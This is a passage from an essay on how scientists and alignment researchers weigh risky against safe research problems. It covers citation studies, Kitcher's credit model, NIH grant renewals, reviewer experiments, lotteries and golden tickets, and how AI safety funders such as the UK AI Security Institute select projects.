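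He also wants institutions to give movers protected time and pair them with established scholars in the new field. A physicist entering alignment could find a co-author who already publishes there without waiting for an institution, and choose a first problem that can be solved mostly with physics. If the paper goes well, the co-author would also be a good person to ask for a reference.

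## Risky problems and research careers

Researchers who stay in one field still have to choose between problems that will almost certainly lead to a paper and problems that may lead nowhere. Risk here means uncertainty about whether a project will succeed, which is different from novelty. *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* (Franzoni and Stephan, 2021) points out that archaeologists who dig at a known site are bound to find something new, even if nobody can tell beforehand how much it will matter. Continuing old work can be riskier than starting something new. For example, James Allison spent years on an antibody that frees the immune system to attack cancer. He kept going with a small biotech company even though cancer vaccines had done poorly, some related antibodies had caused serious harm, and drug companies weren't interested. US regulators approved the drug in 2011, and he shared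 a Nobel Prize in 2018.

In alignment, too, a project's risk doesn't depend only on how new it is. Running an existing evaluation on a newly released model will certainly produce a new result, so it carries little risk. Continuing to work on agent foundations after MIRI gave it up is risky, even though the ideas are old.

### Links between chemicals

The best-known attempt to measure the risks scientists take when choosing research problems comes from biomedicine. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, a 2013 preprint of an article that appeared in *American Sociological Review* in 2015, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans built a network of chemicals from 6,455,756 abstracts. Staff at the US National Library of Medicine had tagged each abstract with the chemicals it discussed, and the researchers linked any two chemicals tagged in the same paper. By 2008 the network had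 about 181,000 chemicals and 85 million links.

They then sorted the links in each year's papers:

- A *repeat* joins two chemicals that an earlier paper had already linked.
- A *new* link joins two known chemicals for the first time.
- A *jump* involves a chemical that wasn't yet in the network.

From 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of published links were repeats, 12.4% were new and 1.8% were jumps. These shares hardly changed, although the ratio of possible new links to known ones rose from 22 to 188. Foster and colleagues infer that scientists increasingly concentrate on what is already known. They may be right, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of chemicals, so the ratio could have risen sharply even if scientists had become somewhat more adventurous.

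The 85.8% is also a share of links, not papers. A paper with six chemical tags contributes 15 links, so it can introduce a new link even if the other 14 are repeats. Repeats aren't necessarily wasted effort either, since a trial that settles whether a known drug works may contain only repeated links.

### The break-even sum

To find out whether risk is rewarded, Foster and colleagues sorted whole papers by the same scheme. A jump project has at least one new chemical, a new project has at least one new link but no new chemical, and a repeat project has neither. Among papers from 1983 to 2002, repeat projects received 8.38 citations on average, new projects 11.00 and jump projects 12.90.

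These averages include only projects that led to a paper. If $p$ is the chance that a project succeeds, the citations a scientist can expect are $p$ times the average. A new project therefore matches a repeat project when

$$p_{\text{new}}\times 11.00=p_{\text{repeat}}\times 8.38,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{repeat}}}=\frac{8.38}{11.00}=0.76.$$

For a jump, the ratio is $8.38/12.90=0.65$. If nine in ten repeat projects succeed, a new project needs a success rate of about 69%, and a jump needs about 58%.

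Foster and colleagues conclude that the extra citations from risky projects don't make up for the extra risk, because they think such projects are unlikely to succeed often enough. But their data contain only published papers, which don't show how often any kind of project fails, so the conclusion rests on their judgement. Someone who believes that new projects succeed 80% as often as repeats would conclude from the same figures that the extra citations do make up for the risk.

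Evidence on failure rates is scarce. Among the preprints Hill and colleagues studied, those with the largest pivots were published about two-thirds as often as those with the smallest, which is close to the break-even point for jumps. But moving away from your own earlier work is different from studying a chemical nobody has studied before, so this is only weak evidence that Foster and colleagues guessed correctly.

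The calculation also leaves out time. If a jump takes twice as long as a repeat project, it has to succeed 1.3 times as often to break even, which is impossible when repeats succeed more than 77% of the time. But Foster and colleagues count citations over only three years, and Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers gather citations late. If jump papers eventually received twice as many citations as repeats, the break-even ratio would fall to 0.5. The averages also come from different people. If stronger laboratories attempt more jumps, their repeat papers might also have exceeded the average of 8.38.

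### Prizewinners

Scientists do take some risks, which is puzzling if citations don't reward them. Foster and colleagues explain this as an occasional gamble on extraordinary recognition. They collected 241,176 papers that 7,594 winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry had written in the 30 years before their awards. These papers contained a larger share of jumps and new links than papers in general. The increases were small in absolute terms but substantial given how rare such links are.

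Foster and colleagues used software to cluster chemicals that often appear together, and these clusters roughly match subfields. Winners stood out most for jumps and for new links within a cluster, rather than for links that bridged two clusters. This matters for intersection work, and it agrees with Li and colleagues' view that breakthroughs often come from close work on one topic.

If risky projects succeed more often than Foster and colleagues assume, there is less to explain. The prize data can't distinguish between the two accounts because they don't show how many people took the same risk and failed.

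A newer study, *The distinctive innovation patterns and network embeddedness of scientific prizewinners* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2025), has a better comparison group. It matched each of 4,470 prizewinners from many fields with up to five non-winners. These scientists worked in the same discipline, had started publishing within two years of the winner, and had almost the same yearly numbers of papers and citations up to the prize. The study compared the two groups' papers on how unusual their combinations of sources were, how far they joined old and recent work, and how interdisciplinary they were.

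The groups looked alike until about five years before the prize, when the winners' papers began to score higher on all three measures. The gap peaked in the year of the prize and lasted for the rest of their careers, but it was small. In the model that also adjusts for patterns of collaboration, winners' papers were about half a percentage point more likely to count as novel before the prize and nearly two points more likely afterwards. The half-point figure includes the early years, when there was no gap, so the difference just before the prize was probably larger.

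Since both groups had the same citations, the study fits the idea that prizes reward something citations miss. It doesn't show that becoming more adventurous wins prizes, and Tian and colleagues don't claim that it does. A scientist who made a discovery six years before the prize might have spent the next five years exploring it, and papers on a new topic would naturally cite unusual combinations of work. The matched scientists were also successful and had long careers, so the comparison leaves out anyone whose risky project ended their career early.

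Winners also had shorter collaborations, and their co-authors shared fewer collaborators. This counts somewhat against the advice to keep working with the same colleagues, which Leahey's research supports. Lasting partnerships seem to help researchers maintain their output, while changing partners is associated with more unusual papers. An alignment researcher who needs a steady publication record for the next job application should probably give more weight to output.

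### Credit and crowded methods

Citations may discourage risk, but the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that competition for credit can encourage people to try unpopular methods. He imagines chemists who all want to know the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods, one of which everyone agrees is more promising. If every chemist picks that method and it doesn't work, they all fail. Selfish chemists who want a prize do better as a group, because some will pick the less promising method if having fewer rivals gives them a better chance of winning.

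Suppose there are 100 researchers. If $n$ people use the stronger method, the chance that it succeeds is $0.8(1-e^{-n/10})$, and for the weaker method it is $0.3(1-e^{-n/10})$. The first few people add a lot and later ones add less, up to ceilings of 0.8 and 0.3. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that both methods can't succeed. With these numbers it is easier to let them succeed or fail independently, and the chance that at least one works is then

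$$1-(1-p_{\text{strong}})(1-p_{\text{weak}}).$$

| People on the stronger method | People on the weaker method | Chance the stronger works | Chance the weaker works | Chance at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.800 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.852 |
| 74 | 26 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.855 |
| 61 | 39 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.858 |

Moving 20 people to the weaker method raises the chance of success from 0.80 to 0.85, because losing them barely lowers the stronger method's chance of success. The best division is about 61 to 39, but nearby divisions do almost as well. As with AE Studio's hundred approaches, the gain would shrink if both methods could fail for the same reason.

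Now suppose that when a method succeeds, one of its users gets the credit, and each has an equal chance. If everyone uses the stronger method, each person has a 0.8% chance of getting the credit. The first person to switch has a 2.9% chance, even though the weaker method probably won't work. Others follow until nobody gains by switching, with 74 on the stronger method and 26 on the weaker. (Kitcher's approximate formula, which divides people in proportion to the two ceilings, gives 73 to 27.) People acting selfishly thus bring the group close to the best result without anyone planning it.

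The model is less encouraging for long shots. If the weaker method's ceiling is below about 8%, nobody switches to it, because the first person to do so would have a worse chance of credit than by staying. AE Studio's illustrative approaches, with a 1% chance each, would be far below that threshold. If 1,000 people worked on the stronger method, each would have only a 0.08% chance there, and a 1% approach would just become worth trying. So credit should draw people to a good second-best direction in a small field, but a long shot may need people who care about the outcome for other reasons.

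Kitcher also considers methods that need a minimum number of people before they make much progress. Suppose a method's chance of success rises slowly at first and reaches its ceiling of 0.3 with 20 people. On Kitcher's formula, a person who joins alone has about a 0.2% chance of credit, so nobody wants to go first, but ten people who move together have a 1.5% chance each. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head who can bring the whole group along. In alignment, an organisation that moves a team of five or ten people into a neglected direction may achieve what advice to individuals cannot.

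### When credit sends people the wrong way

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses similar reasoning to defend giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens argues that this custom allocates researchers efficiently when later successes add little benefit to society. That condition often fails in alignment, because a second safeguard that catches different failures is valuable even when the first one works, and so is an independent check of a safety claim. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects more generally that the custom discourages replication and that the defence assumes findings are replicable.

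The other weak point in Kitcher's model is its assumption that everybody knows how many people use each method and how promising it is. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, dropped this assumption in a computer simulation. They placed 500 simulated researchers at random on a surface where distance stands for how hard it is to communicate. Each one looks at what others within a certain radius are doing, works out how much it would add to each of two projects, and joins the one with the larger expected reward.

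When every researcher could see all the others, they divided themselves sensibly between the projects. When each could see only 12 of the 24 units needed to see everyone, most crowded into the easier project, and below 7 units nobody worked on the harder one. A researcher who sees four people on a popular project assumes that a fifth would help a lot, because the other 300 are out of view. Disagreement about how easy the projects were also led researchers to divide themselves badly, though usually less so. With only 50 researchers, it pushed too many toward the harder project instead.

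Alignment fits Kitcher's assumptions poorly because headcounts are rough and specialists disagree about which areas are tractable. Strevens's *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) considers several ways the credit system can lead too many researchers into one programme. *The credit incentive to be a maverick* argues that using credit to produce the right number of risk-takers is harder than it looks, even in theory.

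In Kitcher's model, scientists who don't solve the main problem get nothing, so a crowded method is a poor bet for each person who joins it. But in Foster's data, a scientist who adds a small result to a popular topic still gets a paper and about eight citations. Where small results earn jobs and grants, a crowded topic is much safer than Kitcher's model implies. The long neglect of most human genes suggests that this is the case in biology.

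### Why a failed project earns so little

A field could encourage risk by rewarding good attempts that fail. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, explain why this is difficult. In their mathematical model, scientists choose how hard to work and how much risk to take, but the people who hand out jobs and prestige see only the results. These people can't tell whether a project failed because it was risky or because the scientist was lazy.

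An invented example shows how the better project for science can be the worse one for the scientist. A safe project has a 90% chance of a result worth 1, and a risky one has a 40% chance of a result worth 3, so the risky project gives science more on average. Scientists worry about their livelihoods, so doubling a reward less than doubles its worth to them. Suppose a reward's worth to a scientist is its square root, and the effort of either project subtracts 0.45 whether or not it succeeds.

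| | Safe project | Risky project | No work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value to science | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Scientist's payoff if rewards equal the value of results | **0.45** | 0.24 | 0 |
| Payoff if failures also earn 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.67 | **0.71** |
| Payoff if results worth 1 earn only 0.5, and failures nothing | 0.19 | **0.24** | 0 |

Scientists choose safe projects when rewards depend only on results, but if failures are rewarded too, their best choice is to do nothing. Cutting the reward for minor results gets them to choose the risky project, but it lowers their payoff from 0.45 to 0.24. Gross and Bergstrom conclude that a scientific community that sets its own rewards won't make this change, even though science would advance faster.

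The model assumes that all scientists are alike and that each does only one project. A scientist who can run several is less likely to end up with no successes, because four independent projects with a 20% chance each have a 59% chance of producing at least one. In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), James Evans, one of the researchers behind the chemical network, suggests rewarding whole groups, or funding people instead of projects so that they can spread risk across their own work.

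### How newcomers to alignment get their problems

Foster and colleagues tried to measure how career pressures affect which problems chemists choose, but nobody seems to have done the same for alignment researchers. Much of the available evidence is testimony journalists have gathered, especially in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the largest funders of AI safety.

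Many people now enter through programmes that pair newcomers with experienced mentors. Applications to one, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), grew about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that it has become nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. This is a sensible way to train people, because newcomers usually learn fastest on a problem their mentor already understands, but it tends to keep researchers distributed across problems as they already are. If every researcher takes on two newcomers, an area of 150 people gains 300 and an area of three gains six. The field triples in size, but each area's share stays the same, and an area without a mentor gets nobody. In Kitcher's model, researchers seeking credit would have gone disproportionately to the small area.

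Students also influence what their supervisors study. In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that students' need for advisers and funders' need for grant recipients had pushed some academics who study language processing toward mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of a model's computations. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and is a critic of the area, attributes its popularity to the views of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers. In 2022 he had already rated it crowded and hard to make progress in. All three know the field well, but these are their opinions about other people's motives.

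Training programmes could replace some of this testimony with data. A programme could ask applicants which problem they would work on if the choice were entirely theirs, then compare the answers with what they worked on and what they were doing two years later. If applicants' own choices were already concentrated on a few popular areas, mentors would not be the main cause of that concentration.

### Company review

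AI companies can also stop their researchers from publishing. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer anonymously that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and posts for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigour. The employee said this affected which projects people were willing to start, since few want to spend months on work that may never be published. A former researcher at the company also said that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its dangers.

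The break-even calculation, using invented percentages, shows how strong such an effect could be. If a paper on a new training method clears review 95% of the time and a paper on a failure in the company's own product clears it half the time, the second paper has to be worth 1.9 times as much to its author when published to have the same expected value. Transformer's account of the review process relies on very few people, and the company may have changed since they knew it. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, remembers being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure.

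Companies can also make risky work easier, because their staff get a salary whether or not a project succeeds, and some staff have access to models that outsiders can't study. Company researchers may therefore be well placed to take on an uncertain project if the company would find the result useful either way, but they may be badly placed if the most likely result would embarrass it. Companies could show how common this problem is by releasing records of papers that their internal review delayed, changed or stopped.

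### Forum reputation and conference papers

Outside the companies, researchers build reputations on online forums or at machine-learning conferences. Many publish first on LessWrong, where detailed comments can arrive within days. The Alignment Forum, its more selective offshoot, admits people who have gained "significant trust" from existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Academics need conference papers, and even the fastest conferences take about three months, according to Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research.

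This split may change which risks people can take. A forum post can describe a failed project in enough detail to show that the author worked hard and learned something, which partly solves Gross and Bergstrom's problem. A conference is less likely to accept a paper about one. But a newcomer who needs the trust of existing members has a reason to choose problems that those members already care about. No study seems to have compared the topics of people who got in with those of people who didn't, so nobody knows how strong this pressure is.

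In a 2023 post, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, described asking researchers outside universities why they don't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. They tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. Adam Gleave, who founded the research group FAR.AI, says that people have usually seen a major paper on social media by the time it reaches a conference. Researchers who can reach their audience without conferences may do little harm to their careers by working on a problem that reviewers dislike, but a doctoral student who needs an academic job can't ignore reviewers so easily.

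Personal acquaintance matters in hiring too. Alex Altair, who recently chose members for his research team Dovetail, told Transformer that an unknown applicant takes much more work to assess than somebody he knows. Relying on acquaintance is reasonable for a small group, but it makes a failed project hurt outsiders more than people with connections, because a well-connected researcher's colleagues know how good the attempt was, while others see only that an outsider has no paper. An outsider working on a risky problem could reduce this disadvantage by writing up a short result early, or by finding one established person willing to follow the work.

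### Short timelines

Some researchers avoid slow projects because they expect very advanced AI within a few years. Hilton, who now runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, says people who expect advanced AI in two years may feel they can't spend time writing papers. AE Studio's decision to turn away from brain-computer interfaces is a stronger example of short timelines affecting the choice of problem.

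The case for a slow project depends on how long alignment work is expected to remain useful. Suppose the time for useful work runs out at a constant rate $h$ per year, so that a project taking $T$ years finishes in time with probability $e^{-hT}$. At a rate of 0.2, a one-year project has an 82% chance of finishing in time and a five-year project 37%, so the slower project has to be about 2.2 times as valuable to be an equally good choice. At a rate of 0.05, it has to be only about 1.2 times as valuable. Two people who disagree only about $h$ can therefore reasonably choose different problems.

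That factor of 2.2 is much smaller than the tenfold disagreements common over importance and tractability. Short timelines alone are therefore not a good reason to drop a slow project that looks ten times as valuable as a quick one, unless the forecast leaves almost no chance of finishing it. But they are a good reason to reorder the work, so someone planning five years on a new theory of agents could try to settle its most doubtful assumption in the first six months, and write up the answer even if it ends the project.

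## How funders treat risky and novel proposals

A researcher who spends five years on a doubtful theory of agents depends on a single result, but a funder can pay for many such projects at once. Suppose each has a 10% chance of producing something important. A researcher with one project will probably fail, while a funder that supports 60 can expect about six successes and has only a 0.2% chance of getting none. Funders can therefore take risks that researchers sensibly avoid, as long as the projects don't all depend on the same assumption.

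In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) point out that public funding officials have reason to be cautious because they answer to politicians, who may prefer steady results to frequent failures and an occasional triumph. Scientists notice this caution and adjust their research. In a survey of researchers supported by Fast Grants, a private programme, 78% said they would change their research significantly if grant agencies didn't constrain them.

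### Which NIH grants get renewed

An ideal test of whether reviewers penalise risk would compare all the proposals a funder received, including those it rejected. Researchers outside the NIH can't see the rejected ones, so Azoulay and Greenblatt examined which existing grants the agency renewed. They used data on 103,164 funding cycles between 1980 and 2015, nearly all for the R01, the standard grant for a scientist who runs a laboratory. About 45% of the cycles led to a renewal.

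They used the papers from each cycle to score how risky the work had been. Because there is no agreed measure of risk, they used four scores and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth on each. For the disruption score, the tenths are of all papers published that year, not of grants. The comparisons adjust for factors including the scientist's age, past citations and past funding, and the institution, committee and year.

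| Measure | What counts as risky | Renewal rate of the riskiest, compared with the safest |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of results | A wide gap between the grant's most-cited and least-cited papers | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| Disruption | At least one paper with a high disruption index | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | Many combinations of topics that are new to the scientist | 6.9 points lower |
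| Standing out | Many combinations of topics that are absent from other grants the same committee approved that year | 4.0 points lower |

On every measure, more of the gap in renewal rates came from an advantage for the safest grants than from a penalty for the riskiest. For disruption, the safest grants were renewed at a rate 8.9 percentage points above that of grants in the middle, and the riskiest at a rate 2.2 points below. If these correlations reflect how committees behave, a scientist with a typical grant would only slightly reduce the chance of renewal by taking more risks, but could raise it considerably by becoming very cautious.

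Grants that scored higher on novelty were renewed more often, by about as much as risky grants were renewed less often. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty as the share of a grant's topic combinations that had first appeared anywhere in the biomedical literature within the previous three years. A funder can therefore avoid projects that might fail and still say truthfully that it rewards new ideas. A new kind of test on a new model would suit such a funder, and so would almost any topic that had just become popular.

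Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that some of the penalty for risk may be justified. A scientist who moves into a new area may be combining ideas in a promising way or going beyond what they know how to do. Hill and colleagues' research on pivots suggests that the second is common, so committees could be right to renew fewer grants when scientists pivot. Committees don't seem to be punishing scientists for abandoning what they proposed, since the penalty for pivoting was about as large when the original proposal had already departed from the scientist's earlier work.

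To test whether the penalty is too large, they reasoned that reviewers should tolerate risk most where they know least, because trying something there teaches them most. But newer investigators generally faced a larger penalty than established ones, and the penalties for pivoting and standing out were larger in more novel areas. The other two measures showed no clear difference by novelty. Among renewed grants, patents cited the riskier ones more often, as one would expect if risky grants had to clear a higher bar.

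The patent result is weaker than it looks, because the risky grants that passed could be better on average even if committees held every grant to the same standard. This would happen if risky grants varied more in quality, since more of those that passed would be far above the standard. For the measure based on the spread of results, the pattern also reversed after adjustment for productivity in the first cycle.

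The data leave out grants that produced no papers, which are the clearest failures, and proposals that the NIH never funded. Azoulay and Greenblatt therefore think the true penalty is larger than their estimate. They don't claim that risk-taking causes non-renewal, and some scientists may have chosen not to reapply.

### Experiments with reviewers

Researchers can get better evidence about causes by assigning proposals to reviewers at random. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) did this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, using a real competition at an American medical school that attracted 150 short proposals on diseases of the hormone system. Each of 142 reviewers scored 15 randomly chosen proposals on a scale of 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them.

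Reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own research. The most distant reviewers scored proposals about one point higher than the closest ones did. Because reviewers were assigned at random, this is good evidence that closeness itself lowered the scores, probably because specialists see more of a proposal's weaknesses. A funder that sends some proposals to specialists and others to generalists should therefore not rank them together by raw score. The result also suggests that a proposal joining two fields might score better than a conventional one, since no reviewer is likely to be close to all of it. If so, the lower success rate of interdisciplinary proposals in Australia must have some other cause.

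Boudreau and colleagues also found that very novel proposals got lower scores. They measured novelty by the share of topic pairs in a proposal that had never appeared together in the biomedical literature. After adjustment for topic, length and the author's record, the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. But a little novelty raised scores, and the most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty.

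Novelty may have hurt proposals in the medical school study but helped grants at the NIH because the two studies measured it differently. The NIH study counted combinations that other scientists might have begun using two years before, while the medical school study counted only combinations with no precedent. Both results would follow if reviewers like recent ideas and distrust unprecedented ones. Another possible reason is that renewal committees see results as well as plans. Boudreau and colleagues also couldn't randomly assign novelty to proposals, so they couldn't rule out that the most novel ideas really were less likely to work.

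Discussion among reviewers may add to the caution. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in two other grant competitions, in which 369 reviewers scored 97 proposals. Most of the reviewers then saw made-up scores, presented as coming from other reviewers, and could revise their own. Those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points on average, on scales of eight or nine points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. Reviewers who saw lower scores also wrote more about the proposal's weaknesses, perhaps because they looked again for problems they had missed.

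The difference is less certain than those averages suggest. In the first competition, reviewers who gave very high scores could only see lower ones, and those who gave very low scores could only see higher ones. Among middling scores, where reviewers could see either, the changes were 0.63 down and 0.56 up, a gap that could easily be chance. When Lane and colleagues compared scores given by the same reviewer, the gap widened again, to 0.91 against 0.51, though with more uncertainty. Collecting all the scores before reviewers see each other's would still be an easy precaution.

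### Golden tickets and lotteries

The way a funder combines scores also affects which proposals win. The NIH mostly ranks proposals by their average score, which favours proposals that nobody dislikes. If five reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 9, with 9 the best, one might get 7 from everybody and the other three 9s and two 3s. The averages are 7 and 6.6, so the proposal that three reviewers thought outstanding loses. Under a "golden ticket" rule, each reviewer may choose one proposal that the funder will support whatever the others think, and the divisive proposal would very likely win. A rule that lets any reviewer veto a proposal makes divisive proposals less likely to win.

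In *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023), biomedical researchers who had held NIH grants ranked real project summaries with invented sets of scores. They would accept a mean score 0.1 points lower in return for an increase of 1 in the variance, which measures how much reviewers disagree. The divisive proposal in the example has a variance of about 8.6, which would be worth 0.86 points and move it ahead of the other. Researchers close to the project's topic had a stronger preference for variance. Applying these specialists' preferences to several sets of real and simulated scores changed about 10% of funding decisions.

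This evidence supports golden tickets only indirectly, because it measures what scientists would like to fund, not whether divisive projects turn out better. Participants also didn't favour proposals that split reviewers into two opposed camps over others with the same variance in scores. When Carson and colleagues cut the budget, participants dropped divisive projects first, and when they raised it, participants didn't add many of these projects. As of 2023, Franzoni and Stephan were running an experiment on decision rules with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which could provide better evidence.

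In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws at random from the rest, as Fang and colleagues suggested for the NIH's top fifth. If reviewers can't rank good proposals reliably, drawing at random is little worse than ranking them, and it saves applicants from polishing a proposal until nobody can object to it. But a lottery doesn't help a divisive proposal whose average score falls below the cut-off. A funder that wants to support riskier work would have to combine the lottery with golden tickets or a lower cut-off.

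Lotteries would also help researchers who study funding. Winners and losers would differ only by chance, so a funder that followed both groups could measure what its grants achieved, including for projects that never led to a paper. An alignment funder might have only 20 winners and 20 losers near the cut-off, too few to detect anything but a very large effect, so several funders would need to combine their data.

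### Long grants and funding people

In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to support three projects. The reviewers liked two and told him to drop the third, a method for altering specific genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it almost certain to fail. He spent most of the grant on it anyway. When it worked, the reviewers of his 1984 renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. Other scientists may have taken the same risk, failed and lost their funding, but their stories don't get told.

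*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) begins with this story and then tests a system designed to make such gambles safer. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American non-profit, chooses scientists instead of projects and lets them change direction freely. It typically appoints them for five years and usually renews the appointment at least once. The first review is lenient, and the second is much more sensitive to performance. A scientist who isn't renewed gets two more years of money to find other support. NIH grants typically ran for three to five years and paid for projects the scientist had planned in detail.

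The study compares 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH grants. It gives more weight to prizewinners who resembled the Howard Hughes scientists before appointment in age, past papers and funding. The Howard Hughes scientists then published 39% more papers overall and 96% more in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more "flops", papers that did worse than any they had published before their appointment.

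If total output rose by 39% and flops by 35%, the share of papers that flopped hardly changed, while a paper's chance of reaching the top 1% rose by about 40%. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate estimates, but it suggests that the scientists had more successes without failing more often per paper. The flops therefore seem to be weaker evidence of riskier bets than Azoulay and colleagues suggest, though failures that never became papers might change this picture. Better evidence of exploration is that the scientists' topics changed more after appointment than the comparison group's.

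The programme's long terms and freedom may not explain the whole effect, since its scientists also got more money, more prestige and perhaps better students. They weren't chosen at random, so the juries may have seen promise that past papers and grants don't show. The blog Nintil calls the effect perhaps too good to be true and doubts that the approach would work beyond a small elite.

Long, flexible grants still look like one of the better-supported ways to encourage risk. They also partly address Gross and Bergstrom's worry that a funder can't distinguish bad luck from laziness, because they go to people with strong records, who are less likely to be lazy, and a strict second review catches those who are. Selecting people by their records is harder in alignment, where many promising people have published little. One compromise would be to fund newcomers for a year on a problem of their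 choice, then offer several years of funding to those who tackled it well, whether or not they solved it.

### How alignment funders choose

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It put about $12 million into technical alignment and oversight in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Azoulay and Greenblatt list it among several private funders of science that have launched initiatives for high-risk research. Because it provides so much of the philanthropic money, applicants may have few other places to apply if it overlooks their research direction.

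Government money has made the field less dependent on a single philanthropist. The largest recent competition is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs with other governments, charities and AI companies. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7% of all applications.

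Seven in eight applicants therefore went out at the first stage, when they had submitted only a 500-word description of the problem and project, similarly short accounts of the timetable and budget, and a list of their best work. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out five criteria for this stage:

- The project is relevant to the institute's priorities.
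- It is feasible, with a realistic plan and ways of dealing with risks.
- It is innovative and goes beyond small improvements.
- It will produce clear, tangible outputs.
- The team has the expertise and track record to deliver.

Novelty earns credit under these rules, and the institute encourages interdisciplinary collaboration where it would increase a project's impact. But a project that might well fail could lose points for feasibility, outputs or both. Azoulay and Greenblatt found the same combination in NIH renewals. A plan to use existing probes on a new kind of model would score well on every criterion. A plan to find out whether a theory of agents can work at all would probably score badly on two of them, even though a funder with 60 projects could take the risk on several like it. Neglectedness isn't a separate criterion, though filling a gap in knowledge can help show relevance.

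The UK AI Security Institute does more to attract people from other fields. *Our priority research areas* lists its priorities as questions for particular disciplines, so that an economist, for example, can look for problems that suit their training. One of the grants went to Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues, who will apply economic theories of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. They are outsiders using what they already know, and the evidence on changing fields suggests that such people do better than those who start again.

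Shortlisted applicants also work with an AISI researcher for about four weeks to improve their proposals, and a separate panel then judges the revised versions. This gives newcomers some of the contacts that help people enter a field, without letting the adviser decide the outcome. Under the guidance, each funder in the coalition can also score proposals by its own criteria. If one funder can support a project that the others dislike, the arrangement would work much like a golden ticket.

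The payment rules differ greatly from the Howard Hughes model. Grant holders normally receive money monthly in arrears, after reporting on milestones, and are paid in advance only in exceptional cases. This protects public money and suits a university that can cover salaries for a month, but a small non-profit may struggle to do so. It also gives a researcher whose first idea fails in the third month a reason to keep working toward the agreed milestones.

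Two other competitions drew fewer proposals. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 300 applications for its grants for systemic safety, which concern the wider systems in which people use AI. According to the institute, more than 150 outside reviewers cut these to 82, and a panel and then the institute narrowed them to 20. The AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and charities set up in 2023 with more than $10 million, chose one group of grantees from over 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists several evaluations of dangerous abilities. Arb Research estimated that 100 or more people were already working in that area.

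It is too early to judge these choices by their results, since the first Alignment Project grants date from February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute expected to open another round that summer, but it later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The institute could already learn from the 41 shortlisted proposals it rejected. If many of those teams found money elsewhere and produced work as good as that of the 60 winners, the final round of review would have added little.

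### Whether to pay for planning

Some alignment researchers argue that funders should pay more people to work out which research would solve the alignment problem. Researchers do much of this thinking in their spare time or while writing grant applications, where they have a reason to make their own project sound essential. Staff at funders and AI companies do it too, but publish little of their reasoning. One supporter guesses that such work gets about 0.1% of alignment funding. Supporters want people to forecast how developers will build and deploy very capable AI, then identify the research those systems would need, including the difficult parts that others avoid. The AI Futures Project, which is funded to make forecasts about AI, already does some of this.

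Planning wouldn't have to help much to be worthwhile. If a funder moves a share $s$ of its budget from research to planning, it breaks even when the productivity of the remaining research rises by a fraction $s/(1-s)$. Moving 1% of the budget would require a gain of just over 1%.

Critics doubt that planners would achieve even that. People who get stuck on a hard technical problem often turn to strategy because it feels easier, and without experiments they may not notice that their ideas are wrong. Researchers tend to favour their own approach, such as interpretability, and a planner would have to choose between approaches with the same kind of subjective judgement. Some critics would rather fund experiments, or recruit talented people who have never worked on alignment. Others accept planning only if the planners already understand the technical problems deeply, which would rule out most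 newcomers.

Supporters reply that large projects such as the Moon landings had people working full-time on the overall plan. The comparison is imperfect because engineers on the Moon programme could test whether a part worked, while alignment researchers disagree about what a solution would look like. But the supporters are right that this disagreement is a reason to study the question. If a particular result would change the minds of two groups, somebody has to identify that result before anyone can run the experiment.

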